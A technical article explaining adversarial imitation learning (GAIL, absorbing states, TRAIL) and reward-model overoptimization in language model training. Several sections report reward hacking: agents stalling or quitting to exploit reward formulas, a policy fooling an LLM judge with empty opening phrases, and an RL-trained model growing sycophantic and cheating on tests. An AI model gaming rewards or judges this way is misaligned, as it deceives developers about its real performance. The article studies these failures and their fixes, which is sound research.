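The simplest way to imitate an expert is behavioral cloning, which trains a network on recordings of the expert to predict what the expert would do in each situation. A small error can take the agent into a situation the recordings don't cover, where it is likely to make a larger error. Ho and Ermon avoided this with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which compares the agent's behavior over whole episodes with the expert's.

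The comparison uses the occupancy measure, a discounted count of how often a policy $\pi$ reaches a state $s$ and takes an action $a$ there:

$$\rho_\pi(s, a) = \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ gives less weight to later steps. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a visit 100 steps from now counts 37% as much as an immediate one. Different policies have different occupancy measures, so an agent that matches the expert's measure has the expert's policy.

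Ho and Ermon started from a procedure with two steps: infer the expert's cost function by inverse reinforcement learning, then train an agent to keep that cost low. They proved that these two steps together solve a single problem:

$$\min_\pi \; -H(\pi) + \psi^*(\rho_\pi - \rho_E)$$

Here $H$ is the entropy of the policy's actions, $\rho_E$ is the expert's occupancy measure, and $\psi^*$ measures the mismatch between the agent's occupancy measure and the expert's. The form of $\psi^*$ depends on which cost functions the method allows. If it allows all of them equally, the agent must match the expert exactly. This is impractical because a finite set of recordings omits most of what the expert might do, and the agent would have to avoid everything omitted. Earlier methods allowed only weighted sums of hand-picked features. An agent can do as well as the expert on every such cost and still behave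 differently. In Ho and Ermon's tests, a simulated four-legged robot trained with either of two such methods performed worse than one taking random actions.

GAIL allows any cost function that is negative everywhere, with a penalty that adapts to the expert data. The problem then becomes

$$\min_\pi \; \mathrm{JSD}(\rho_\pi, \rho_E) - \lambda H(\pi)$$

up to a constant. This is the divergence that an ideal GAN minimizes, applied to state-action pairs instead of images, with an optional bonus for entropy. Training repeats four steps:

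1. Run the current agent and record its states and actions.
2. Update the discriminator to give the expert's pairs higher values than the agent's.
3. Give each of the agent's pairs the reward $-\log(1 - D)$.
4. Update the agent by reinforcement learning, with a limit on how far one update can move it.

$D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) still presents $-\log(1 - D)$ as the standard GAIL reward. Ho and Ermon used the opposite labels, which gives the same reward.

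### Results with few demonstrations

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. They trained an expert on each task's true reward and kept about 50 state-action pairs from each of its demonstrations. The table gives results for six tasks on a scale where random actions score 0% and the expert scores 100%.

| Task | Fewest demonstrations | Cloning, fewest | GAIL, fewest | Most demonstrations | Cloning, most |
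|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −4% | 101% | 25 | 84% |
| Hopper | 4 | 1% | 101% | 25 | 95% |
| Walker | 4 | 0% | 73% | 25 | 24% |
| Ant | 4 | 39% | 76% | 25 | 77% |
| Humanoid | 80 | 13% | 107% | 240 | 59% |
| Reacher | 4 | 82% | −61% | 18 | 98% |

GAIL did far better than cloning on the five walking and running robots. On Reacher, where an arm moves its tip to a target, GAIL did worse than random actions when trained on four demonstrations. A small entropy bonus raised its score to 28%, still well below cloning.

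Part of GAIL's lead over cloning comes from Ho and Ermon thinning out the recordings. Cloning is competitive with GAIL when both receive full recordings, according to *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018). GAIL also needs far more practice than cloning. With four demonstrations, the discriminator had about 200 expert state-action pairs, while the agent typically took 25 million steps in the simulator. The discriminator can easily memorize so few expert pairs, as in the image discriminators that Karras and colleagues studied.

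### How the reward formula can favor stalling or quitting

An agent that matches the expert perfectly gets a value of 0.5 for every pair. Its reward at each step is then $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. With a discount of 0.99, an episode that ends after $T$ steps earns

$$0.69 \times \frac{1 - 0.99^T}{1 - 0.99}$$

Finishing in 50 steps earns about 27, and never finishing earns about 69. If the expert finishes in 50 steps, the agent can earn more by lingering in states the expert also visits. A common alternative reward, $\log D$, is always negative, so it has the opposite bias, toward ending the episode early. The table compares both rewards with the logit of $D$, which a related method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), uses as its reward.

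| Reward formula | Each step | End after 10 steps | End after 50 steps | Never end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log(1 - D)$ | 0.69 | 6.6 | 27.4 | 69.3 |
| $\log D$ | −0.69 | −6.6 | −27.4 | −69.3 |
| $\log D - \log(1 - D)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

AIRL's reward is zero when the discriminator outputs 0.5, but training doesn't start there, because the discriminator can easily recognize an untrained agent. If it outputs 0.1 for everything the agent does, the reward is −2.2 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, ending the episode after 10 steps gives a return of −21, while continuing for 50 steps gives −87. The agent therefore learns to end the episode early before it has learned anything about the task.

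Kostrikov and colleagues show that the bias survives even a discriminator trained to convergence. In their example, the expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. The agent goes from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1, to state 2 again, and only then to the goal. Half of the expert's moves are from 1 to 2 and half are from 2 to the goal. For the agent, the shares are a half and a quarter, with the remaining quarter for the move back. The optimal discriminator and the resulting rewards are therefore:

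| Move | Expert's share | Agent's share | $D$ | $-\log(1 - D)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.69 |
| 2 back to 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1.10 |

The discriminator correctly gives the move back no reward. But the detour lets the agent collect the reward for moving from 1 to 2 twice, so with a discount factor of 0.99 it earns 2.44, compared with 1.78 for the expert's direct route. The direct route earns more only if the discount factor is below about 0.73, which would make the agent give very little weight to rewards more than a few steps ahead.

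This does not contradict Ho and Ermon's proof, which assumes that episodes never end. In practice they do, and implementations usually give zero reward from then on. If every other reward is positive, this strongly penalizes the agent for ending an episode. If every other reward is negative, the agent can avoid further negative rewards by ending the episode early.

The bias can also make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with one that always returned 0.5 and trained an agent on Hopper, a one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. Without using any demonstrations, the agent reached about a third of the expert's score, more than behavioral cloning did, because a constant positive reward is enough to teach it to stay upright. Some of GAIL's success on robots that can fall may therefore come from the reward formula. HalfCheetah's episodes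 do not end early, so GAIL's lead there must come from the discriminator.

### A learned reward for the end of the episode

The remedy is to let the discriminator score the ending too. Kostrikov and colleagues add an absorbing state, which the agent enters when an episode ends and never leaves. A marker in the state description identifies it. The expert's recordings receive the same addition, so the discriminator can learn whether the expert tends to finish. If the last step earns $r_{\text{last}}$ and each later step in the absorbing state earns $r_{\text{end}}$, the total from the last step onwards is

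$$r_{\text{last}} + \gamma\, r_{\text{end}} + \gamma^2 r_{\text{end}} + \dots = r_{\text{last}} + \frac{\gamma}{1 - \gamma}\, r_{\text{end}}$$

If the discriminator again returns 0.5 everywhere, now including the absorbing state, an agent that finishes in 50 steps earns 27.4 before finishing and 41.9 afterwards. The total is 69.3, the same as for never finishing, so the formula no longer favors either choice. If the expert finishes more often than the agent, the discriminator can raise the absorbing state's reward and make finishing worthwhile.

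Kostrikov and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot arm with two tasks that call for speed, reaching one of three blocks and pushing one block next to another. They recorded people doing the tasks in virtual reality. With $-\log(1 - D)$ and no absorbing state, the agent failed completely despite 600 demonstrations. With an absorbing state whose reward was learned, it quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations. The fix also improved results with AIRL's reward formula on robots that need to stay upright.

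Kostrikov and colleagues' system also needed about a tenth as much practice as GAIL on average, because it reused old experience. It trained the discriminator on a buffer of the agent's past steps, and rescored each step with the current discriminator whenever the agent trained on it. Strictly, old steps should be weighted to correct for how the agent has changed since, but training worked well without these weights. They added a gradient penalty because a discriminator trained this way easily overfits.

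A language policy usually receives one reward for a finished answer, so this bias does not arise in the same form. It could return if a judge graded each step and developers added up the grades, because grades that were always positive would favor answers with more steps.

### Automated search for a reward formula

Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, divide adversarial imitation into two separate steps. The discriminator estimates the density ratio between expert and agent, and a formula turns the logarithm of that ratio, $\ell$, into a reward. Most earlier work had improved the discriminator and left the formula unchanged, but they searched automatically for a better formula.

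Their search started from four known formulas. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, combined pairs of them into new ones, written as code. For each candidate, the program trained an agent to play a simplified version of Space Invaders and measured the Wasserstein distance between the agent's behavior and the expert's. The best candidates became the parents of the next round. After 200 candidates and three hours, the winner was

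$$r(\ell) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(\ell)\,\big(\tanh(\ell) + 1\big)$$

which equals $\sigma(\ell)\,\sigma(2\ell)$. The table compares it with the four formulas that the search started from. FAIRL, the one not described above, uses $-\ell e^{\ell}$.

| $\ell$ | GAIL | $\log D$ | AIRL | FAIRL | Discovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.13 | −2.13 | −2 | 0.27 | 0.002 |
| −1 | 0.31 | −1.31 | −1 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
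| 0 | 0.69 | −0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.31 | −0.31 | 1 | −2.72 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 2.13 | −0.13 | 2 | −14.78 | 0.86 |

During training, many of the agent's steps had a log ratio between −1 and 0, with a tail near −2 that Chirra and colleagues associate with random behavior. GAIL's formula gives a step with a log ratio of −2 about 18% of the reward for a perfect match, while the discovered formula gives it less than 1%. The discovered formula also stays between 0 and 1, which may keep training steady. FAIRL's rewards have no lower bound, and it performed poorly throughout.

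On Space Invaders, the new formula reduced the distance from the expert by 20% compared with GAIL and raised the score by 12.5%. It also beat the older formulas on most measures in two other games and five robot tasks, although AIRL had a slightly better median on the robot tasks. A second search produced formulas of nearly the same shape, so the result was probably not luck.

However, the discovered formula is always positive, like GAIL's, and has the same survival bias. At a ratio of one, an agent earns 9.9 for finishing in 50 steps and 25 for never finishing. The tests would not have exposed this bias, because the robot tasks had a fixed length and a player who survives longer in the games can score more. Chirra and colleagues attribute the poor results of AIRL and $\log D$ in the games to negative rewards that encouraged agents to end early. They also report that giving the games a fixed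 length made performance much worse. The search may therefore have selected a formula that suits games where surviving longer helps. A robot that should finish quickly would still need an absorbing state.

### How irrelevant features replace useful ones

A discriminator can also separate the expert from the agent for the wrong reason. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, studied robot arms that learn from camera images. A recording of an expert lifting a block differs from the agent's attempts in useful ways, such as whether the block is in the air. It also differs in ways that don't matter, such as the lighting or the positions of other objects. If the useful features $u$ and the irrelevant features $v$ are independent, the ideal logit is a sum:

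$$\ell = \log \frac{p_E(u)}{p_\pi(u)} + \log \frac{p_E(v)}{p_\pi(v)}$$

As the agent learns to lift the block, the first term shrinks towards zero, but the second does not, because the agent cannot change the lighting or the other objects' starting positions. A discriminator that keeps improving must therefore rely increasingly on irrelevant features. This problem may be worse for robots than for image generators, which control every pixel their discriminators receive and could correct such differences.

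The irrelevant term can ruin the reward even though it is the same for good and bad actions. Suppose useful features give a good action a logit of 2 and a bad one a logit of −2. Under GAIL's formula, their rewards differ by 2. If the irrelevant features then lower both logits by 8, to −6 and −10, the rewards differ by only 0.002. Also, once the irrelevant features separate the two sets almost perfectly, the discriminator has hardly any loss left to reduce by using the useful ones.

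Żołna and colleagues demonstrated this with a task in which a robot arm lifts a red block. One version added two irrelevant blocks, both in the 100 human demonstrations and in the agent's practice. The discriminator memorized the blocks' starting positions in all 100 demonstrations, and it classified 25 new demonstrations as the agent's. To confirm the cause, they started the agent's training episodes from the same block positions as the demonstrations, so that the positions no longer distinguished the two. The agent then did much better.

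They also trained agents on a reward of 1 for every expert image and 0 for every image from the agent, which is what a discriminator would give if it could tell the two apart perfectly using details irrelevant to the task. The agents could still learn something because their training data included the expert's recordings. They reached about half the score of the best method on the plain lifting task, but almost never lifted the red block when the extra blocks were present.

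### Forcing the discriminator to ignore the starting scene

Żołna and colleagues' remedy, which they call TRAIL, starts from pairs of image sets that only irrelevant features can tell apart. They used the first 10 images of each expert and agent episode. The arm has hardly moved by then, so nothing in these images indicates skill. The discriminator trains normally on the full episodes but must not be able to classify the early images. With $G$ for the usual discriminator objective, $s_E$ and $s_A$ for ordinary expert and agent images, and $\hat{s}_E$ and $\hat{s}_A$ for the early ones, it maximizes

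$$G(s_E, s_A) - \mathbf{1}\big[\text{accuracy}(\hat{s}_E, \hat{s}_A) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\big] \; G(\hat{s}_E, \hat{s}_A)$$

The second term reverses the training on early images whenever the discriminator classifies at least half of them correctly. This doesn't require anyone to list the irrelevant features. Results were about equally good with 1 to 20 early images but gradually got worse with more than 20, presumably because later images contain useful information. Images from a robot that moves at random in both settings worked as well as early images.

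TRAIL also stops the agent's episodes early. Training labels the agent's behavior as negative even when the agent does the task correctly, and the discriminator can then fit that label only by using irrelevant features. TRAIL therefore restarts an episode once the discriminator's score has stayed above its median so far for 10 consecutive steps, so the agent's successes rarely appear among the negatives.

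The table shows how much each part contributed on the lifting task. The score is the number of steps, out of 200, for which the robot held the block up, so it is not a success rate. Each value is the approximate best average in the first 12 hours of training. Augmentation included random cropping and changes in brightness.

| Method | Lift | Lift with two extra blocks |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL with early stopping, no augmentation | 115 | 5 |
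| GAIL with early stopping and augmentation | 165 | 30 |
| TRAIL, no augmentation | 165 | 10 |
| TRAIL with augmentation | 155 | 180 |

With the extra blocks, the robot needed both the constraint and augmentation. TRAIL also reached the level of the human demonstrations in three harder tasks that ordinary GAIL could not do: stacking blocks, stacking a banana and inserting a block. An agent trained on the true reward, which was 1 for each step with the task complete and 0 otherwise, managed only the lifting task. The learned reward worked better here because it can give useful feedback long before the first success.

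In another test, the expert's gripper was a different color from the agent's. GAIL with early stopping performed worse, but TRAIL still outperformed the human demonstrations.

TRAIL depends on finding data in which only irrelevant features differ. Żołna and colleagues acknowledge that this may be impossible if those features change during an episode. Text has no obvious equivalent of the early images, because even the first sentence of an answer can be good or bad.

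### Information bottlenecks, slope limits and ablations

Other researchers restricted the discriminator without specifying which features it should ignore. Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, pass each input $x$ through an encoder that turns it into a noisy code $z$, and the discriminator receives only the code. Training limits how much information the code carries:

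$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(E(z \mid x) \,\|\, r(z)\big)\big] \le I_c$$

$E(z \mid x)$ is the distribution of codes for an input, $r(z)$ is a fixed reference distribution, and $I_c$ is the limit on the information in the code. The penalty for exceeding the limit rises during training while the code carries more information than $I_c$ and falls while it carries less, much as adaptive augmentation adjusts its strength.

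When expert and agent inputs are equally common, telling them apart perfectly takes one bit per input, or 0.69 in the units of the formula. If the limit $I_c$ is lower than that, no discriminator can separate them perfectly, so the reward cannot disappear in the way described above. But the limit does not determine what the code contains. If the positions of two irrelevant blocks identify the expert more reliably than the agent's skill does, the code will contain the positions.

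Żołna and colleagues make the same objection to all general-purpose regularization. The discriminator needs the red block's position to give a useful reward, so a restriction that hid every block's position would also hide the relevant information. Strong regularization could even make things worse when the irrelevant features are easier to learn. Their test of spectral normalization supports this objection, since it did slightly better than ordinary GAIL but still failed with the extra blocks. A small discriminator on top of a frozen, untrained image network did better. With early stopping, it outperformed cloning on that task but scored lower than TRAIL.

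Slope limits seem to matter more for agents that reuse old experience. *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis, 2020) argues that these agents perform well only if the learned reward has a limited slope near the data. This agrees with Kostrikov and colleagues' reason for adding a gradient penalty.

*What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) is the broadest comparison, with more than 500,000 trained agents. It found that regularizing the discriminator mattered only on harder tasks, such as controlling a simulated humanoid. Spectral normalization worked best overall, but standard supervised-learning methods such as weight decay often did equally well. Results with artificial experts also did not reliably predict results with human demonstrations. Most of GAIL's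 early evidence, including all of Ho and Ermon's, came from artificial experts.

Chirra and colleagues later took their regularization settings from that study and used them in three simple video games. The table gives GAIL's scores, where 1 is the expert's level, and the average score for their discovered reward formula.

| Regularization of the discriminator | Asterix | Breakout | Space Invaders | GAIL average | Discovered formula, average |
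|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.18 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Weight decay | 1.44 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Spectral normalization | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

GAIL had its best average score with no regularization. The gradient penalty helped in two games but more than halved the score in the third. Spectral normalization, which performed best overall in Orsini and colleagues' study, was the worst choice for GAIL here, but it did not lower the average score with the discovered formula. The settings may not suit these games, but the result also shows that the reward formula and the regularizer interact, so a regularizer's success with one formula is weak evidence that it will help with another.

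### KlaskTron-IL: a sensible feature that failed as a reward

In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) tested imitation learning on a robot version of Klask, a tabletop game in which two players use magnets under the board to move pegs and try to hit a ball into the opponent's goal. Their discriminator received the positions and velocities of the ball and both pegs, along with the agent's action. To keep training stable, they paused the discriminator whenever it correctly identified more than 75% of the agent's behavior.

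The agent played badly even though training went well by the usual measures. The discriminator's accuracy stayed between 55% and 60%, and its loss was about 0.68, close to the 0.69 of a discriminator that cannot distinguish expert from agent. The agent mostly drifted to the center of its side and waited. In 20% of episodes a player lost by moving its own peg into its goal, compared with 16% for behavioral cloning. However, the agent scored slightly more often than the cloned agent, with 0.116 goals per episode against 0.102.

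Sohm and colleagues tested what the discriminator had learned by taking situations from expert play and changing only the distance between the peg and the ball. The logit fell steadily as the distance grew, so the discriminator had learned that experts stay close to the ball. But the logit varied only between 0.00 and 0.09, which corresponds to $D$ between 0.50 and 0.52. Under GAIL's usual formula, staying next to the ball would earn less than 7% more per step than staying far away. Errors elsewhere in the reward could easily outweigh such a small difference.

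Sohm and colleagues caution against blaming the narrow range. The expert's commands stayed within 0.2 meters per second, but the agent could command up to 1.0, and it used exactly that maximum on 99.65% of steps. The discriminator may therefore have separated the two by speed alone. Its low accuracy only partly fits this explanation, since speed should have allowed almost perfect separation. The pauses may have kept the discriminator from fully learning the difference in speed, in which case its accuracy near 50% does not show that the agent was close to the expert.

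They describe their test as a measure of what the discriminator responds to, not as an explanation of the agent's failure or evidence of a fundamental limit of GAIL. They trained only one GAIL agent, so the reported spread in its results comes from repeated games, not repeated training. The discriminator also received only single moments of play, without the history that might distinguish waiting from preparing a shot. They suggest that a discriminator like this could still help people design a reward by identifying features that experts share, even if its scores vary too little to train an agent on.

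## Frozen reward models and AI judges

In adversarial imitation, the discriminator keeps learning while the agent trains, but language model developers usually fit a reward model once, on comparisons between answers from the starting policy, then freeze it. Reinforcement learning against that model is like training a GAN whose discriminator stopped learning before the generator's first update. As the policy changes, it produces answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, and nothing corrects the scores those answers get.

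Developers normally stop training long before the policy collapses onto the highest-scoring output, and the policy may have improved a great deal by the time they stop. The harm from freezing the reward model or judge therefore depends on how far training can move the policy before its true quality starts to fall.

### Measuring overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) made the first systematic measurement of this problem in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments of true quality would have been too expensive, so they replaced them with scores from a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons. Finally,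 they optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against a proxy and used the gold model to measure the true quality of its answers.

They optimized against the proxy score in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws $n$ answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing the policy's weights. Reinforcement learning, here with PPO (proximal policy optimization), updates the weights. With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising.

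Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. The gain in gold score closely followed these formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and between reward models. In the first formula, $a$ is the initial rate of improvement and $b$ determines how quickly that rate falls. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. They note that the second formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

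For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so each $n$ corresponds to a known distance. The gain peaks where its derivative, $a - 2bd$, is zero:

$$d^* = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad R^* = \frac{a^2}{4b}$$

The table works this out for two invented reward models, both with $a = 1$.

| Samples ($n$) | Distance ($d$) | Gain if $b = 0.2$ | Gain if $b = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
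| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 1.22 | −0.42 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 | −0.84 |

With the better reward model, the gain peaks at 1.25 after about 1,400 samples. Doubling $b$ halves the best possible gain and moves the peak to about 12 samples. Drawing too many samples does little harm with the better model, but with the worse one it soon produces answers worse than the starting policy's.

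For reinforcement learning, the same calculation puts the peak at $d^* = e^{a/b - 1}$, with a gain of $b\,d^*$. The gain falls back to zero at $e \approx 2.7$ times that distance. Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If the formula holds that far, a policy trained for about 2.7 times as many steps as it needs to reach the peak will lose its entire gain.

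Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further in KL divergence than best-of-n sampling did for the same improvement. A KL divergence that is safe with one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe with the other. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

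These experiments probably underestimate the problem. The gold and proxy models are the same kind of network and may share errors, and human labels can differ from what people want. Gao and colleagues also say their policies were too weak to cause some of the worst forms of exploitation.

### Larger reward models and more comparisons

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores, and the fitted constants changed smoothly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000; with fewer, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on four times as many different comparisons helped, but training four times on the same ones did not.

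Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and saw no sign that the larger one found the reward model's errors sooner. The larger policy started out better and gained less, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same distance from the initial policy, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both policies are small by current standards.

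In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied the effect of data more closely, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and tested each on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers per prompt. They applied best-of-n sampling to these answers, and also reweighted them to approximate the KL-penalized optimum.

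The highest gold score each proxy could reach grew with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy under best-of-n sampling, $\sqrt{\log M}$ accounted for 99% of the variation in this score, compared with 80% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57% for $M$. Growth with $\log M$ fit almost as well, and returns diminish fast in both cases. If the score were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%.

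A simple model explains the slow growth. Suppose that true quality varies between answers like independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best of $m$ draws is then about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log m}$ above average. A policy with a KL divergence of $K$ can do roughly as well as picking the best of $e^K$ answers, but $M$ comparisons provide information on at most $2M$ answers. Aouad and colleagues proved that the gain therefore cannot exceed

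$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the second term, moving the policy further cannot raise this limit and may lower true quality. The KL divergence that developers allow should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

The proof assumes that developers choose which pairs to compare without using any information about the answers' quality. It doesn't cover collecting comparisons on a policy's newest answers, which Aouad and colleagues leave to future work. They also used no human judgments and trained no policy, so their results may not carry over exactly to reinforcement learning.

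### What a KL penalty changes

A KL penalty is the usual protection against overoptimization, but Gao and colleagues found that it helped no more than stopping training early. It only made the policy settle closer to the starting policy. At any given distance from the starting policy, runs with a penalty had higher proxy scores than runs without one, but the same gold scores.

In the first section's three-answer example, the penalty coefficient likewise determined only how far the policy moved along a single path from better answers to the worthless one. Developers still need an independent measure of quality to choose the coefficient, just as they would to choose when to stop.

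Gao and colleagues warn that their finding may depend heavily on training settings. PPO also discourages large changes from a recent version of the policy, which slows the drift from the starting policy. This discouragement seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit KL penalty, though Gao and colleagues do not know why.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) later reported a similar trade-off in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained with and without a penalty. Reinforcement learning made the model more helpful but more sycophantic, meaning that it more often gave up a correct answer when the user disagreed. The penalty removed 41% of the increase in sycophancy and 26% of the gain in helpfulness. On programming tasks, it removed 25% of the increase in cheating on tests and 42% of the gain in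 problems solved. A penalty that reduced only exploitation would have preserved much more of the improvement.

### How far the comparison with GANs holds

Researchers disagree about whether GANs are a useful guide to these failures. In an online forum discussion, one participant argued that when one model supervises another and both are learning, they can settle on outputs people would consider bad, and gave overoptimization as an example. A co-author of the overoptimization study replied that its reward models trained only on the original policy's outputs, whereas a GAN's discriminator keeps training on the generator's new outputs. He expected retraining the reward models to reduce overoptimization, and considered mode collapse in GANs largely unrelated to it.

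A formula in the study supports the point about retraining. Suppose that developers divide training into $k$ rounds, collect fresh comparisons before each, and cover an equal distance in every round. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, the total gain is

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d + b \log k)$$

Retraining thus adds $b\,d \log k$ at distance $d$. The formula implies that the peak is $k$ times as far away and $k$ times as high, because the policy can climb to a new peak in every round. These gains cannot grow indefinitely, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to break down when rounds become too short.

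Retraining leaves $a$ unchanged, so it does not remove every kind of error. Suppose that a reward model's score is true quality plus independent random noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores two points above average is expected to be only one point better than average, because selecting for high scores favors noise as much as quality. A new reward model would have its own noise. But this kind of error alone would never make quality decline, so the fall in the measured curves must have another cause, such as larger errors on unfamiliar answers. Fresh comparisons on those answers should help reduce such errors.

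The participant who drew the comparison also made an argument that holds even when only one model is learning. A scorer may be accurate on typical outputs, but maximizing its score steers the search towards outputs where its errors are largest. This applies to both a reward model and the frozen classifier behind the Inception Score. Models that learn together can also settle on bad outputs, as in CycleGAN, where several networks trained together produced maps with hidden data.

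In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that when language model policies and their evaluators adapt to each other, they often stabilize shared blind spots instead of removing them. This is a hypothesis, not a measured rate. It is most plausible when the labels repeat the scorer's mistakes, for example because the same AI judge supplies them. Correct labels on the policy's new answers would expose an error if the scorer can represent the difference.

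A frozen reward model cannot cause the cycling seen in GANs. A policy trained without a KL penalty loses variety even when its scorer is perfect, so mode collapse does not prove that the scorer is wrong.

Overoptimization also occurs in methods that train the policy directly on a fixed set of comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also describes these methods, with quality measured by GPT-4's judgments. A curve with the best-of-n shape fit about equally well, so the exact formula matters less than the rise and fall in quality. Like training with a frozen reward model, these methods rely on comparisons that developers collected before the policy changed.

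### AI judges that accept empty answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that a policy can game an AI judge even when the judge has a reference solution. Such a judge seems better protected than a small reward model because it is a capable language model and can compare an answer with the solution. The researchers trained a policy on questions with known answers. A frozen judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, received the question, the reference answer and the policy's response, and decided whether the response was correct. The policy earned 1 point for a yes and 0 for a no.

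Training collapsed, with the policy's responses shrinking to fewer than 30 tokens and its KL divergence from the starting model rising sharply. The responses had become generic phrases that introduce a solution, with no solution after them, and the judge consistently accepted them. The policy probably found this exploit easily, because language models often begin solutions with such phrases, so it only had to stop early, and the same trick worked on many questions.

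Zhao and colleagues then tested a range of judges on five sets of questions, using ten responses with no content, such as punctuation marks and generic openings. The table shows how often the judges accepted these responses. The worst case is the highest acceptance rate for a single response on a single set of questions. Agreement with people is measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

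| Judge | Accepted on average | Worst case | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | – |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on graded answers | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| The same, with added negatives | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

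Measuring the judges' agreement with people did not reveal the problem. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did, yet accepted about two thirds of the empty responses. Zhao and colleagues measured agreement on ordinary answers from a language model, and a policy may stop producing such answers once it trains against the judge. The judges in the table date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may be more resistant.

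Larger judges were not reliably safer. In the Qwen2.5 family, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models best combined accuracy with resistance to empty responses, while the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models were easier to fool. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote over five attempts lowered the average acceptance rate from 66.8% to 50.9% for the 72-billion-parameter model, but raised it from 12.6% to 40.4% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

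Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt often worked better. For Qwen2.5-72B, this reduced the acceptance rate on grade-school mathematics from 87.6% to zero. On general reasoning questions, the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1%, and a judge often needs to see those questions to decide whether an answer is right.

The repair in the last row of the table added negative examples to the judge's training data. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 of the original 160,000 graded answers, had GPT-4o-mini write a new step-by-step solution to each question, kept only the first sentence of each solution, and labeled it as wrong. The first sentence of a solution rarely contains the answer, so this labeling is almost as easy as marking a GAN's outputs as fake. None of the ten test responses appeared in the new data, so the repair generalized to unfamiliar wording.

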